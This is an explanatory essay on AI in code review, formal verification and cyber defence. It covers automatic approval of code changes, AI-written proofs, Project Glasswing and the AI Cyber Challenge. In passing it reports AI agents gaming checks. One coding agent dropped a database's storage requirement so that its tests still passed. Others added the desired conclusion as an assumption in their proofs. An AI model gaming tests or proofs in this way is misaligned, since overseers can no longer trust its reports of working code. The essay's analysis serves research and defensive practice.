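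The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires zero, one or two human approvals for a change, depending on its risk. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang, Osmani and Lunt (2026) report that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. This is evidence against the fear that less human review must soon lead to more broken code, though the mix of changes may also have shifted over the summer.

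### The defenders' reply

Defenders of RADAR can accept all this and still think Meta made a sensible decision. A company doesn't need to prove that human review adds nothing if it can limit the damage from being wrong. Meta introduced RADAR gradually, kept sensitive code out of it and can pause any automated use that causes an incident. If the runbook deletes a function that turns out to be needed, engineers can revert the deletion and stop the runbook.

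Vercel took similar care. Its classifier labelled pull requests for about three weeks before engineers could see the labels, which then stayed visible for a time before they had any effect. The company decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above three times its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks of live releases tripled, or if engineers turned against the idea.

They can also point to what reviewers did with the time they saved. At Vercel the average reviewer went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large, high-risk pull requests waited 9 hours for a first review, down from 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This may be a better argument than the revert figures, because even if reviewers used to catch an occasional fault in low-risk code, they could prevent more harm by spending that time on payments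 or login systems. However, reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk pull requests, almost the same share as before. In the one rollback that followed an incident, the classifier had correctly labelled the change high risk, and a person had approved it.

The approach depends on sorting changes correctly, so *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* recommends a separate check on the sorting decisions. Vercel's classifier labelled 92% of security-related pull requests high risk and missed the other 8%, though a separate rule requires human review for designated parts of the code. The classifier also defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines, so it is poorly suited to detecting omissions, such as a check that the author forgot to write.

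Pausing after an incident works only if someone notices the problem. The flaw in the photo company's image library went unnoticed for months, during which the change that introduced it was not reverted and did not count against its author. Meta's definition of an incident includes serious security problems, but the score can reflect only those that someone has found. RADAR would have sent the image library to a human reviewer because it is open source, but a private copy of the same code might have qualified for automatic approval. Low revert and incident rates are therefore much better evidence of reliability than of security.

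Developers may also learn less if they review less code. Adams and colleagues mention an analysis in which the effect on shared knowledge looked acceptable so far, but they give no figures and warn that the balance could change as automation expands. At Vercel, people still chose to review 43% of low-risk pull requests, and the company thinks some teams do so to share knowledge.

### Which companies could copy it

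Few companies could reproduce RADAR in full. Abreu and colleagues trained their model on 1,981 serious incidents from 16 months in one part of Meta, each traced to a particular change. A company with ten incidents a year would need about two centuries to collect as many. The companies most likely to manage this are very large online services that have kept careful incident records for years. They would also need good automated tests and gradual releases, because RADAR relies on both.

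Researchers are trying to make risk scores available to others. *DRS-OSS* (2025) presents an open-source scorer that runs on a single 20 GB graphics processor. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, estimates risk from the change alone so that its method can work on a new codebase. These remove some technical obstacles, but a small company would still have too few incidents to check whether the score works on its own code.

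Simpler routing rules need no incident history. Vercel's classifier uses a general-purpose model and costs about $51 a week. Benjamin Stark of the software company Ona describes a list of fixed conditions for automatic approval, including that the change must not touch databases, infrastructure or login code. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot can now approve pull requests, so a company can also buy the approval step. A company using any of these would have to start with very safe changes and track which ones it reverts, because it would have little other evidence for deciding which changes to approve automatically.

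Automatic approval has also reached open-source software, which Meta's own system excludes. PyTorch (2026), a widely used machine-learning project, planned a version of RADAR limited to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), that version is now in use.

Mistakes in such a project are harder to undo, because other firms may already have built the faulty version into their products, as with the image library. Makers of medical devices or car software have the same problem, so they have less reason than Meta to rely on catching mistakes after release.

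## The case for replacing reading with tests and proofs

Risk-based routing still leaves people to read the dangerous changes. A more ambitious approach is for people to specify exactly what a program must do and for machines to check that it does. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, imagines developers stating the properties they want and letting AI write both the code and a proof that the code has them. Developers would then have no more reason to read the code than they now have to read the machine instructions a compiler produces from their source code. If that worked, doubling the amount of code would require more computing time but no additional human readers.

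De Moura (2026), who created the proof-checking system Lean, adds a security argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Reviewers can't reliably spot a deliberately subtle vulnerability, and an attacker who has studied a project's tests can plant one that passes them. It is harder to get a vulnerability past a proof that covers every input.

### What each kind of check can show

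An example test for a function that sorts numbers might check that it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], which only shows that the function works on that list. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed its tests.

In property-based testing, the developer writes a rule that the output must follow, such as "no number is smaller than the one before it", instead of specifying a particular answer. A tool then generates thousands of lists and looks for one whose output breaks the rule. It will often try cases that the developer forgot, such as a list with repeated numbers. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that infers these rules from existing code, and it found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas (*Finding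 bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*). But property-based testing would probably miss a fault that appears only in lists of more than a million numbers, because the tool might never generate a list that long.

Fuzzing also generates inputs, but it usually looks for crashes. Nobody has to specify the right answer, so it works well on old code, and it is one way a researcher might have found the flaw in the image library. But it would usually miss a sorting function that puts numbers in the wrong order, because the function doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the general point that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

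Type and memory safety rule out only certain kinds of fault, but they do so for every input. A type checker rejects a program that passes text to a function expecting a number. A memory-safe language such as Rust stops ordinary code from writing outside its allotted memory, so the malicious image file would probably have crashed the program instead of letting an attacker run commands. Neither kind of safety prevents other mistakes, such as displaying every picture upside down.

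Formal verification covers every input and any property that someone can state precisely, but stating the property is difficult even for a sorting function.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof checker would correctly accept the program.

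The obvious repair is to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. That rules out the empty list but still allows a program that throws away duplicates. The specification has to say that each number appears exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Here is what four programs do with the list [5, 3, 5]:

| Program | Output | In order? | Same numbers? | Same number of times? |
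|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | [] | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts and drops duplicates | [3, 5] | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns the input unchanged | [5, 3, 5] | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts correctly | [3, 5, 5] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the input is *a* and the output is *b*, the full specification for sorting has two conditions. Each *b*ᵢ must be at most *b*ᵢ₊₁, and every value *v* must occur equally often in *a* and *b*. For plain numbers, only one output meets both conditions, but a program could take a week to produce it, since neither condition limits running time. If the company is sorting photos by date, the specification also needs a rule for which of two photos from the same day comes first.

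Researchers find equally weak specifications in AI-written work. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

They also re-ran a published method for generating verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be. Dafny had confirmed other properties of those programs, such as that they would eventually finish. The method's sample prompt didn't state the expected result either, so the fault is more in how people report verification rates than in the model.

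### Why proofs suit AI

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called a kernel can confirm every step, regardless of how the proof was found. A model can therefore guess, backtrack and write thousands of lines of ugly reasoning, and a failed attempt only wastes computing time. An AI reviewer's mistaken approval is more dangerous because nothing automatically exposes it.

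People used to write such proofs by hand. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C and a proof that the code does exactly what its specification says (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2009 that the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

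AI has greatly reduced the human work of producing proofs without making them much shorter. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving an ordinary coding agent a whole lemma, one of the intermediate claims in a larger proof, without restricting how it writes the proof. In *Vero*, a test of AI agents on whole codebases (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the best agent ended with a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. That ratio of about 17 lines of proof per line of code isn't far below seL4's, but no one has to write or read those lines.

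The kernel itself can be wrong. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program prove any statement, true or false. The September notes from Lean (2026) report three more such flaws, which AI adversarial testing found. Running a second, independent checker helps, and one called nanoda did not have the July bug. But Ramana Kumar, who found that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda.

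Agents can also cheat without breaking the kernel, for instance by adding the desired conclusion as an assumption. Ye and colleagues' grader screened for this and rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, therefore recommends running some tests on AI-written Lean code before trusting it. These checks take far less work than reading a thousand-line proof, and machines can do many of them.

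### What AI can verify in late 2026

A common benchmark in 2025 was "vericoding", in which a model received a formal specification and had to write code and a proof that the code met it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that it had more than 12,000 problems and that the pass rate in Lean was 27% when the benchmark was released. The rates were 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 82% in Dafny. The order makes sense because Dafny and Verus hand much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author must supply more of the steps.

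By August 2026 the tests had become much harder. Ye and colleagues built 43 Lean codebases from real projects in areas such as cryptography and distributed systems, and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. Agents had 90 minutes to write each codebase and prove it met its specifications. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 codebases, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Ten codebases were not completed by any agent. Most of the remaining proofs needed facts that held across a whole codebase, which the agents failed to discover. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the best agents now would probably score higher.

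In five cases an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new code met its specification, but it was slower. A company would have to set a speed requirement separately, perhaps with an ordinary test.

Results are much worse when the system has to write the specification too. Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system on competition problems in Rust, starting from English descriptions, and it succeeded in only 7.79% of attempts. The best previously published rate was 5.51%, for GPT-5.5.

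Proofs about existing software have advanced faster than these scores might suggest. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the company's work with the verification firm Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests. Claude extended those tests to every input under 64 megabytes by proving that the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length in its title.

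An attempt to prove this about the photo company's image library would have failed until someone fixed the memory flaw. But the proofs cover only the 239 places where the fuzz tests enter the libraries. They also assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of Linux and the RISC-V processor, which few servers use. For the more common x86 processors, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof about a complete Linux program.

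Proving things about the compiled program avoids having to trust the software that compiles and supports it, which can have bugs of its own. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a memory error. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on, which the proof had not covered.

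Some verified software is in everyday use. Tolmach and Klaus mention cryptographic code in the Linux kernel. In *AlphaProof Code*, published in November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google report that their agents proved several of the main security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read old messages. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code. Signal is an unusually good candidate, though, because cryptographers had already worked out in detail what such a protocol should guarantee.

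### Who checks the specification?

If nobody reads the code, a mistake in the specification goes straight into the product. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of building security software with coding agents and proofs, describes two such mistakes that passed every proof: an encoder that worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a key-derivation routine that had two elements the wrong way round.

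The best measurement of this problem comes from Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*. They took 500 real issues from Python projects, prepared a formal specification for each, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the issues. The ranges below cover three proof systems.

| What the model worked from | Fixes that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue and a specification the model wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
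| The issue and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Part of the last gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change. The correct specification still added 6.9 percentage points over giving the model that information alone. But specifications that the model wrote itself produced no gain. Other AI models audited those specifications and passed only 56% of them. Most of the rejected ones were accurate about the behaviour they covered but left out part of what the issue required.

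The study also supports the case for specifications over tests. The auditors searched for inputs on which a test-passing fix behaved differently from the project's own fix, and only 58.2% of the model's attempts survived. Giving the model a correct specification in structured English raised the test score to 97.8%, but only 80% survived the auditors' search. With formal specifications, almost every fix that passed the tests also passed verification.

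So a person, or at least something more reliable than the model that writes the code, has to review the specification. Supporters reply that the specification is much shorter than what it replaces. Chaudhuri and colleagues' 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves. But a reviewer would otherwise have read the code, not the proof, so those 26,000 lines should be compared with the length of the code rather than with the proof, which is 250 times as long.

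The amount of reading saved by reviewing a specification instead of code varies enormously. The top-level specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. By contrast, the main theorem for an AI-written version of zlib in Lean takes up four lines in slides from Lean (2026). The theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, which is easy to review. However, a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Ruling that out takes a longer specification that describes the compressed format, or ordinary tests, which this version of zlib also passed.

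Short specifications therefore work best for properties that are valuable on their own, such as the absence of memory errors. Anthropic could reuse almost the same claim across 123 libraries, so reviewing it carefully once was worth the effort. A specification can also stay the same while the code changes. Lorica suggests that proofs could therefore speed up AI coding, since an agent can keep rewriting a program to make it faster and check each version for mistakes against the same theorem.

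The exact behaviour of a commercial product is harder to specify. Nobody has a formal definition of a photo app that is pleasant to use, and a proof could not have made the deletion program account for a police request that its specification left out. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, uses proofs for rules that are easy to state, such as that a shop's stock never falls below zero, and leaves people to decide the requirements. This would catch some serious faults but leave much of the code to other kinds of checking.

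Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that more ordinary programming can be specified exactly than one might expect. Their method produced working specifications for 242 of the 266 larger Python tasks in a second set. Most of the failures were changes that only renamed or moved code. But while writing each specification, their system had access to the correct fix and the tests, which developers don't have when they start a new feature.

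### Code that nobody specified

Most software in use has no formal specification, and its authors may have left long ago. Fuzz tests, which Anthropic used, can help fill this gap because they already record something the authors wanted, and published standards can help too. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the same project, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format.

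Where neither exists, an agent can try to describe what the code does now, but it may describe something else. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells verification services, report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of etcd, a database that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model in a well-known paper about the underlying method. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

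Testing the description against the program can catch many of these errors. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They ran each copy and the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, have passed, and the work has produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

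A crash is clearly a bug, but many other oddities are harder to judge, because Python has no precise written definition and a faithful copy only records what the program does. Someone has to decide whether each oddity is a mistake or behaviour that existing Python programs depend on.

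## The case that AI-driven attacks oblige defenders to use AI

Most software in use today has no specification and no proof behind it, and an attacker can search it with an AI system just as its developers can. Many people who work on security conclude that developers need to search it first. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI makes it cheaper and faster to find flaws in software and to exploit them.
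2. Defenders who work at human speed will therefore face more attacks than they can handle.
3. AI gives defenders the same ability to search for flaws.
4. So defenders have to use it.

Good evidence already supports the first step. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because the safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

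OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* says "Human-only response cannot keep pace," but this claim is more of a forecast. Nichols (2026), in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, argues that a malicious update to an open-source package can reach thousands of systems before many security teams know it exists, and nobody can read every update by hand. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by September software makers had issued patches at record rates, while no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

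Governments have made the argument too. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (22 June 2026), the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. They wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same." In August, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged governments and companies to give defenders "cyber-capable AI". Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

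Many of these supporters have a commercial interest in the argument. AI laboratories sell the models, security firms build them into products, and Nichols runs the security business of the software company Elastic. They may still be right, and they know more than most people about what the models can do. But their interest is a reason to look closely at the step from "attackers use AI" to "you should buy AI", which is also the step they explain least.

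### Why defenders might gain more than attackers

It isn't obvious that defenders would gain an advantage if both sides had the same AI tools. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, observes that attackers have historically had the structural advantages. Supporters of AI-assisted defence think AI could change this, for several reasons.

Defenders can give an AI system their source code, design documents and a working copy of the product to test. Someone attacking a closed product usually has only the compiled program, or just a website. This advantage helps the photo company protect its private server code, but it doesn't help the image library, whose code anyone can read. The advantage may be shrinking, because Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can work backwards from a compiled program to find flaws in it.

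Defenders can also search for flaws before release. If an AI system had caught the memory flaw in the original pull request, the developer would have corrected a few lines that afternoon, without a disclosure process or customers waiting for an update. Even after release, one patch can protect every user who installs it.

An early search helps defenders more if attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose the image library has 100 flaws and any AI search finds 80 of them. The maintainer searches first and fixes all 80. If the attacker's search would have found the same 80, it now finds nothing. If the two searches are independent, the attacker finds 80% of the remaining 20, or 16 flaws, and may need only one to attack.

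There is some evidence that AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities overlap. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports a complaint from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that researchers with the same AI tools kept sending his project the same vulnerabilities. This suggests that fixing what today's tools find would remove much of what attackers with those tools could use, and that an unfixed flaw found by one researcher won't stay secret for long.

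The argument also relies on defenders getting the best models first, because an attacker with a better model would find other flaws. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a gap between the newest restricted models and the open-weight models that anyone, including an attacker, can download and run. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), which gives an idea of how long such a gap lasts. That head start helps defenders only to the extent that they finish and install repairs before it ends.

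Carlini and colleagues also cite fuzzing as a precedent. When large-scale fuzzing began, people worried that it would help attackers find vulnerabilities, and it did. But fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz service runs them on important open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become one too "eventually", though they concede that attackers could benefit more in the short term. The precedent is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer stops at finding a crash, while Mythos Preview can go on to write the exploit.

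### How an AI system finds and repairs a flaw

Suppose the photo company now runs such a system on its image library. The early steps below follow the procedure Carlini and colleagues used with Mythos Preview.

The system works on a copy of the library in an isolated environment with no internet connection. It first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and the file that reads image headers, which handles data from strangers, gets a 5. Agents then each take a different file, starting with the highest-rated, so that they don't all find the same flaw.

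An agent reads its file and proposes a flaw, for example that nothing checks the picture's declared size against the amount of data that follows, then runs the library to test the guess. A memory-error detector halts the program whenever it touches memory outside its allotted space, so wrong guesses about this kind of flaw are easy to discard. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reported 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No such detector exists for a flaw that lets the wrong people view a private album, because recognising it requires knowing who the company meant to give access.

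Once the agent can reproduce a failure, another agent judges whether the problem matters, which removes bugs that would affect one user in a million. OpenAI ran a similar procedure on its own systems, and 37% of the findings were duplicates. Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software, and OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after that check. The findings that agents didn't reproduce weren't necessarily wrong, since some test environments lacked components the software needed.

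The system then looks for the underlying cause, writes a patch and rebuilds the library. It retests the library with the malicious file to see whether the failure has gone, and runs the project's ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. If either check fails, it tries again. Some systems also fuzz the patched version for a while, in case the patch is incomplete.

People come in at several points, though companies differ on how many:

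| Stage | What the AI system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | Ranks files by risk | Decides which systems the agents may test |
| Confirming the flaw | Reproduces the failure and merges duplicates | Checks serious reports before they go to a maintainer |
| Patching | Writes and tests the change | Reviews the patch and authorises its release |
| After release | Repeats the original test on the live system | Investigates if the flaw is still there |

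Patch review is the hardest of these to drop. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simple AI agents 63 flaws to repair, each with an input that triggered it. One agent correctly patched 33 of them and the other 31. Some other patches passed every automatic check but were wrong, so two reviewers had to read the results. The models cost $341 to run, and the human checking took two person-weeks.

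### The AI Cyber Challenge

Those 63 flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its final, in August 2025, was the largest test until then of whether software could find and repair vulnerabilities without human help.

The organisers planted new flaws, most of them modelled on historical ones, in real open-source programs written in C and Java. Because the flaws were new, a language model couldn't recall the answers from its training. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final, and each had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not intervene. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two. Late submissions earned less, and a team with too many wrong submissions lost part of its score.

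According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and submitted patches for 11.

DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for vulnerability reports, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" was any successful submission, including a judgement on whether someone else's bug report was valid. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or more than $8,000 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The second figure overstates what a single system would cost, because seven teams were doing the same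 work, but it leaves out the two years they spent building the systems.

The final was also partly a test of ordinary engineering. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to rival systems that stopped working partway through. They found that standard fuzzing could discover 34 of the 63 planted flaws in laboratory conditions without a language model. They estimate that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Every scored project also came with a ready-made fuzzing set-up, which many companies' software lacks.

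The contest showed that machines could, at least sometimes, do the whole procedure on real programs. The finalists then tried their systems on software in everyday use, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. A month later Anthropic announced a model that could do much of this work with a short prompt and a simple set-up.

### Project Glasswing and its counterparts

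Project Glasswing is an attempt to give defenders this head start. Anthropic expected other companies to build models like Mythos Preview soon, so it gave the model first to organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

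Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay for it. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Members search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and share what they learn. When Anthropic itself finds a serious flaw in an open-source project, it or an outside security firm normally reproduces the problem and checks for an existing fix before writing to the maintainer. Some maintainers have asked for reports without these checks.

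In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May had identified checking and patching as the slow step, so Anthropic also began moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them. On 6 October it announced that members would move into a permanent scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

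Limiting access to a short list of members makes misuse less likely, but it excludes nearly every defender. OpenAI has given more weight to that drawback. CyberScoop quotes its view that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a tier called Blue for common defensive work and a more restricted tier called Red for specialised work such as simulated attacks. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September 2026. The company also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mainly for water utilities, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. For open-source projects, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits checking AI findings before maintainers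 see them.

Google has concentrated on fixing vulnerabilities. Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that does this, as a research project. Google now sells it as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes connecting CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, so that a maintainer receives a proposed patch along with the crash report. Microsoft joined Glasswing at the launch to search its own software for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and its cloud platform was one of four services through which other members could use the model.

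### What else has to be true

Attackers' use of AI does not by itself show that AI is the best defence for a particular organisation. If criminals use a model to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords, a second login step that requires no AI may still stop the criminals from logging in.

Searching source code with AI helps only against attackers who exploit flaws in that code, and attackers often get in other ways. Martin reports that models from four AI companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. An organisation also has to control the code to fix the flaws it finds. A dental practice can't patch its appointment software, but it benefits if the supplier searches that software with AI and the practice installs the updates.

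A defender that uses AI to find vulnerabilities must then be able to act on the results. Poireault quotes Quincy Castro, head of security at the software firm Chainguard, on banks that used frontier models to "find vulnerabilities they are not equipped to fix". OpenAI concedes the general point in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026): "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization."

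Finally, spending the next pound on AI has to do more good than spending it on the alternatives. Suppose a hospital expects ten break-ins over the next decade. Six would begin with a stolen password, three with a known but unpatched flaw, and one with an unknown flaw in the hospital's own software. The hospital can afford only one measure, and each would prevent 80% of one kind of break-in.

| Measure | Break-ins prevented at today's rates | Break-ins prevented if AI triples attacks through software flaws |
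|---|---|---|
| Second login step | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Faster patching | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| AI search of its own code | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how AI-driven attacks can change what an organisation should do without making an AI search the best choice. The hospital should switch from the login step to faster patching. For a software company, which has far more of its risk in its own code, an AI search could easily be the better option. The hospital might still use AI to test updates more quickly, or to sort through security alerts, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. The evidence from bug-finding supports only some of the many ways to use AI in defence.

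The Five Eyes agencies seem to take a similar view. Their statement recommends AI for defence, but first lists five practical actions: reducing what is exposed to the internet, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems, restricting who has access and preparing for incidents. They describe these as "not new" and expect success to come from "getting the basics right". Britain's cyber agency is building an AI system to defend government networks, but one of its senior officials advises organisations to keep improving security "the traditional way" in the meantime, because nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

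Most supporters would accept this. The open letter calls for stronger access controls as well as AI, and in *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says the company is investing heavily in both. Supporters disagree with sceptics mainly about whether the basics will be enough, which probably depends on the defender.

AI-driven attacks may be hardest on organisations that have never spent much on security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that they could get by with so little because attackers had little incentive to target them. Cheaper attacks would remove that protection, and the paper predicts that AI defence will offset only a little of the added risk. A powerful model won't help such an organisation much if it has nobody to act on the findings, which is why OpenAI's offer to water utilities includes training and hands-on help.

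The argument is strongest for developers whose software many others use. The photo company might reasonably accept some risk to its own servers, but the firms that built its image library into their products never agreed to that risk, and their customers may not know the library exists. If an inexpensive AI search would find the flaw, the company owes it to those firms and customers to run one. A volunteer who maintains a similar library in her spare time can put just as many people at risk, but she may not have time to check the search results.

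## The case that AI helps attackers more than defenders

When an AI system searches a copy of the image library for flaws, its mistakes harm nobody. But much other defensive work, such as changing a firewall or shutting out a suspected intruder, happens on systems that people are using. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that this stops defenders from using AI as freely as attackers can.

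### Why attacks are easier to automate

Chismon begins with a maxim, which he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political. An attacker mostly has to answer questions such as whether she has an exploit for a particular vulnerability. As Martin reports the argument, the answer is clear because the exploit either works or doesn't. An AI agent can see that an attempt failed and try something else without asking anyone.

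Defenders often have no such signal. If a company tightens its firewall and nobody breaks in, the new rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop. A wrong move can also cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to work remotely and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

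The difference matters most when the AI is unreliable, because a model that is good enough for an attacker may be much too unreliable for a defender. If an attacker's agent succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 60 attempts. By the same calculation, a defender's agent that makes the right change 95% of the time has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 changes to live systems.

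Even if an AI system writes a correct fix in a minute, installing it can still require money, permission and a time when the system can be offline. A hospital that has to restart its patient-records server, for example, may need every ward to agree and then have to wait for planned downtime.

*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, independently reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an attacker's agent only has to reach its goal, but a defender's agent has to work out where the intruder is, what he has taken, which response to use and whether it worked, while avoiding false alarms and keeping services running.

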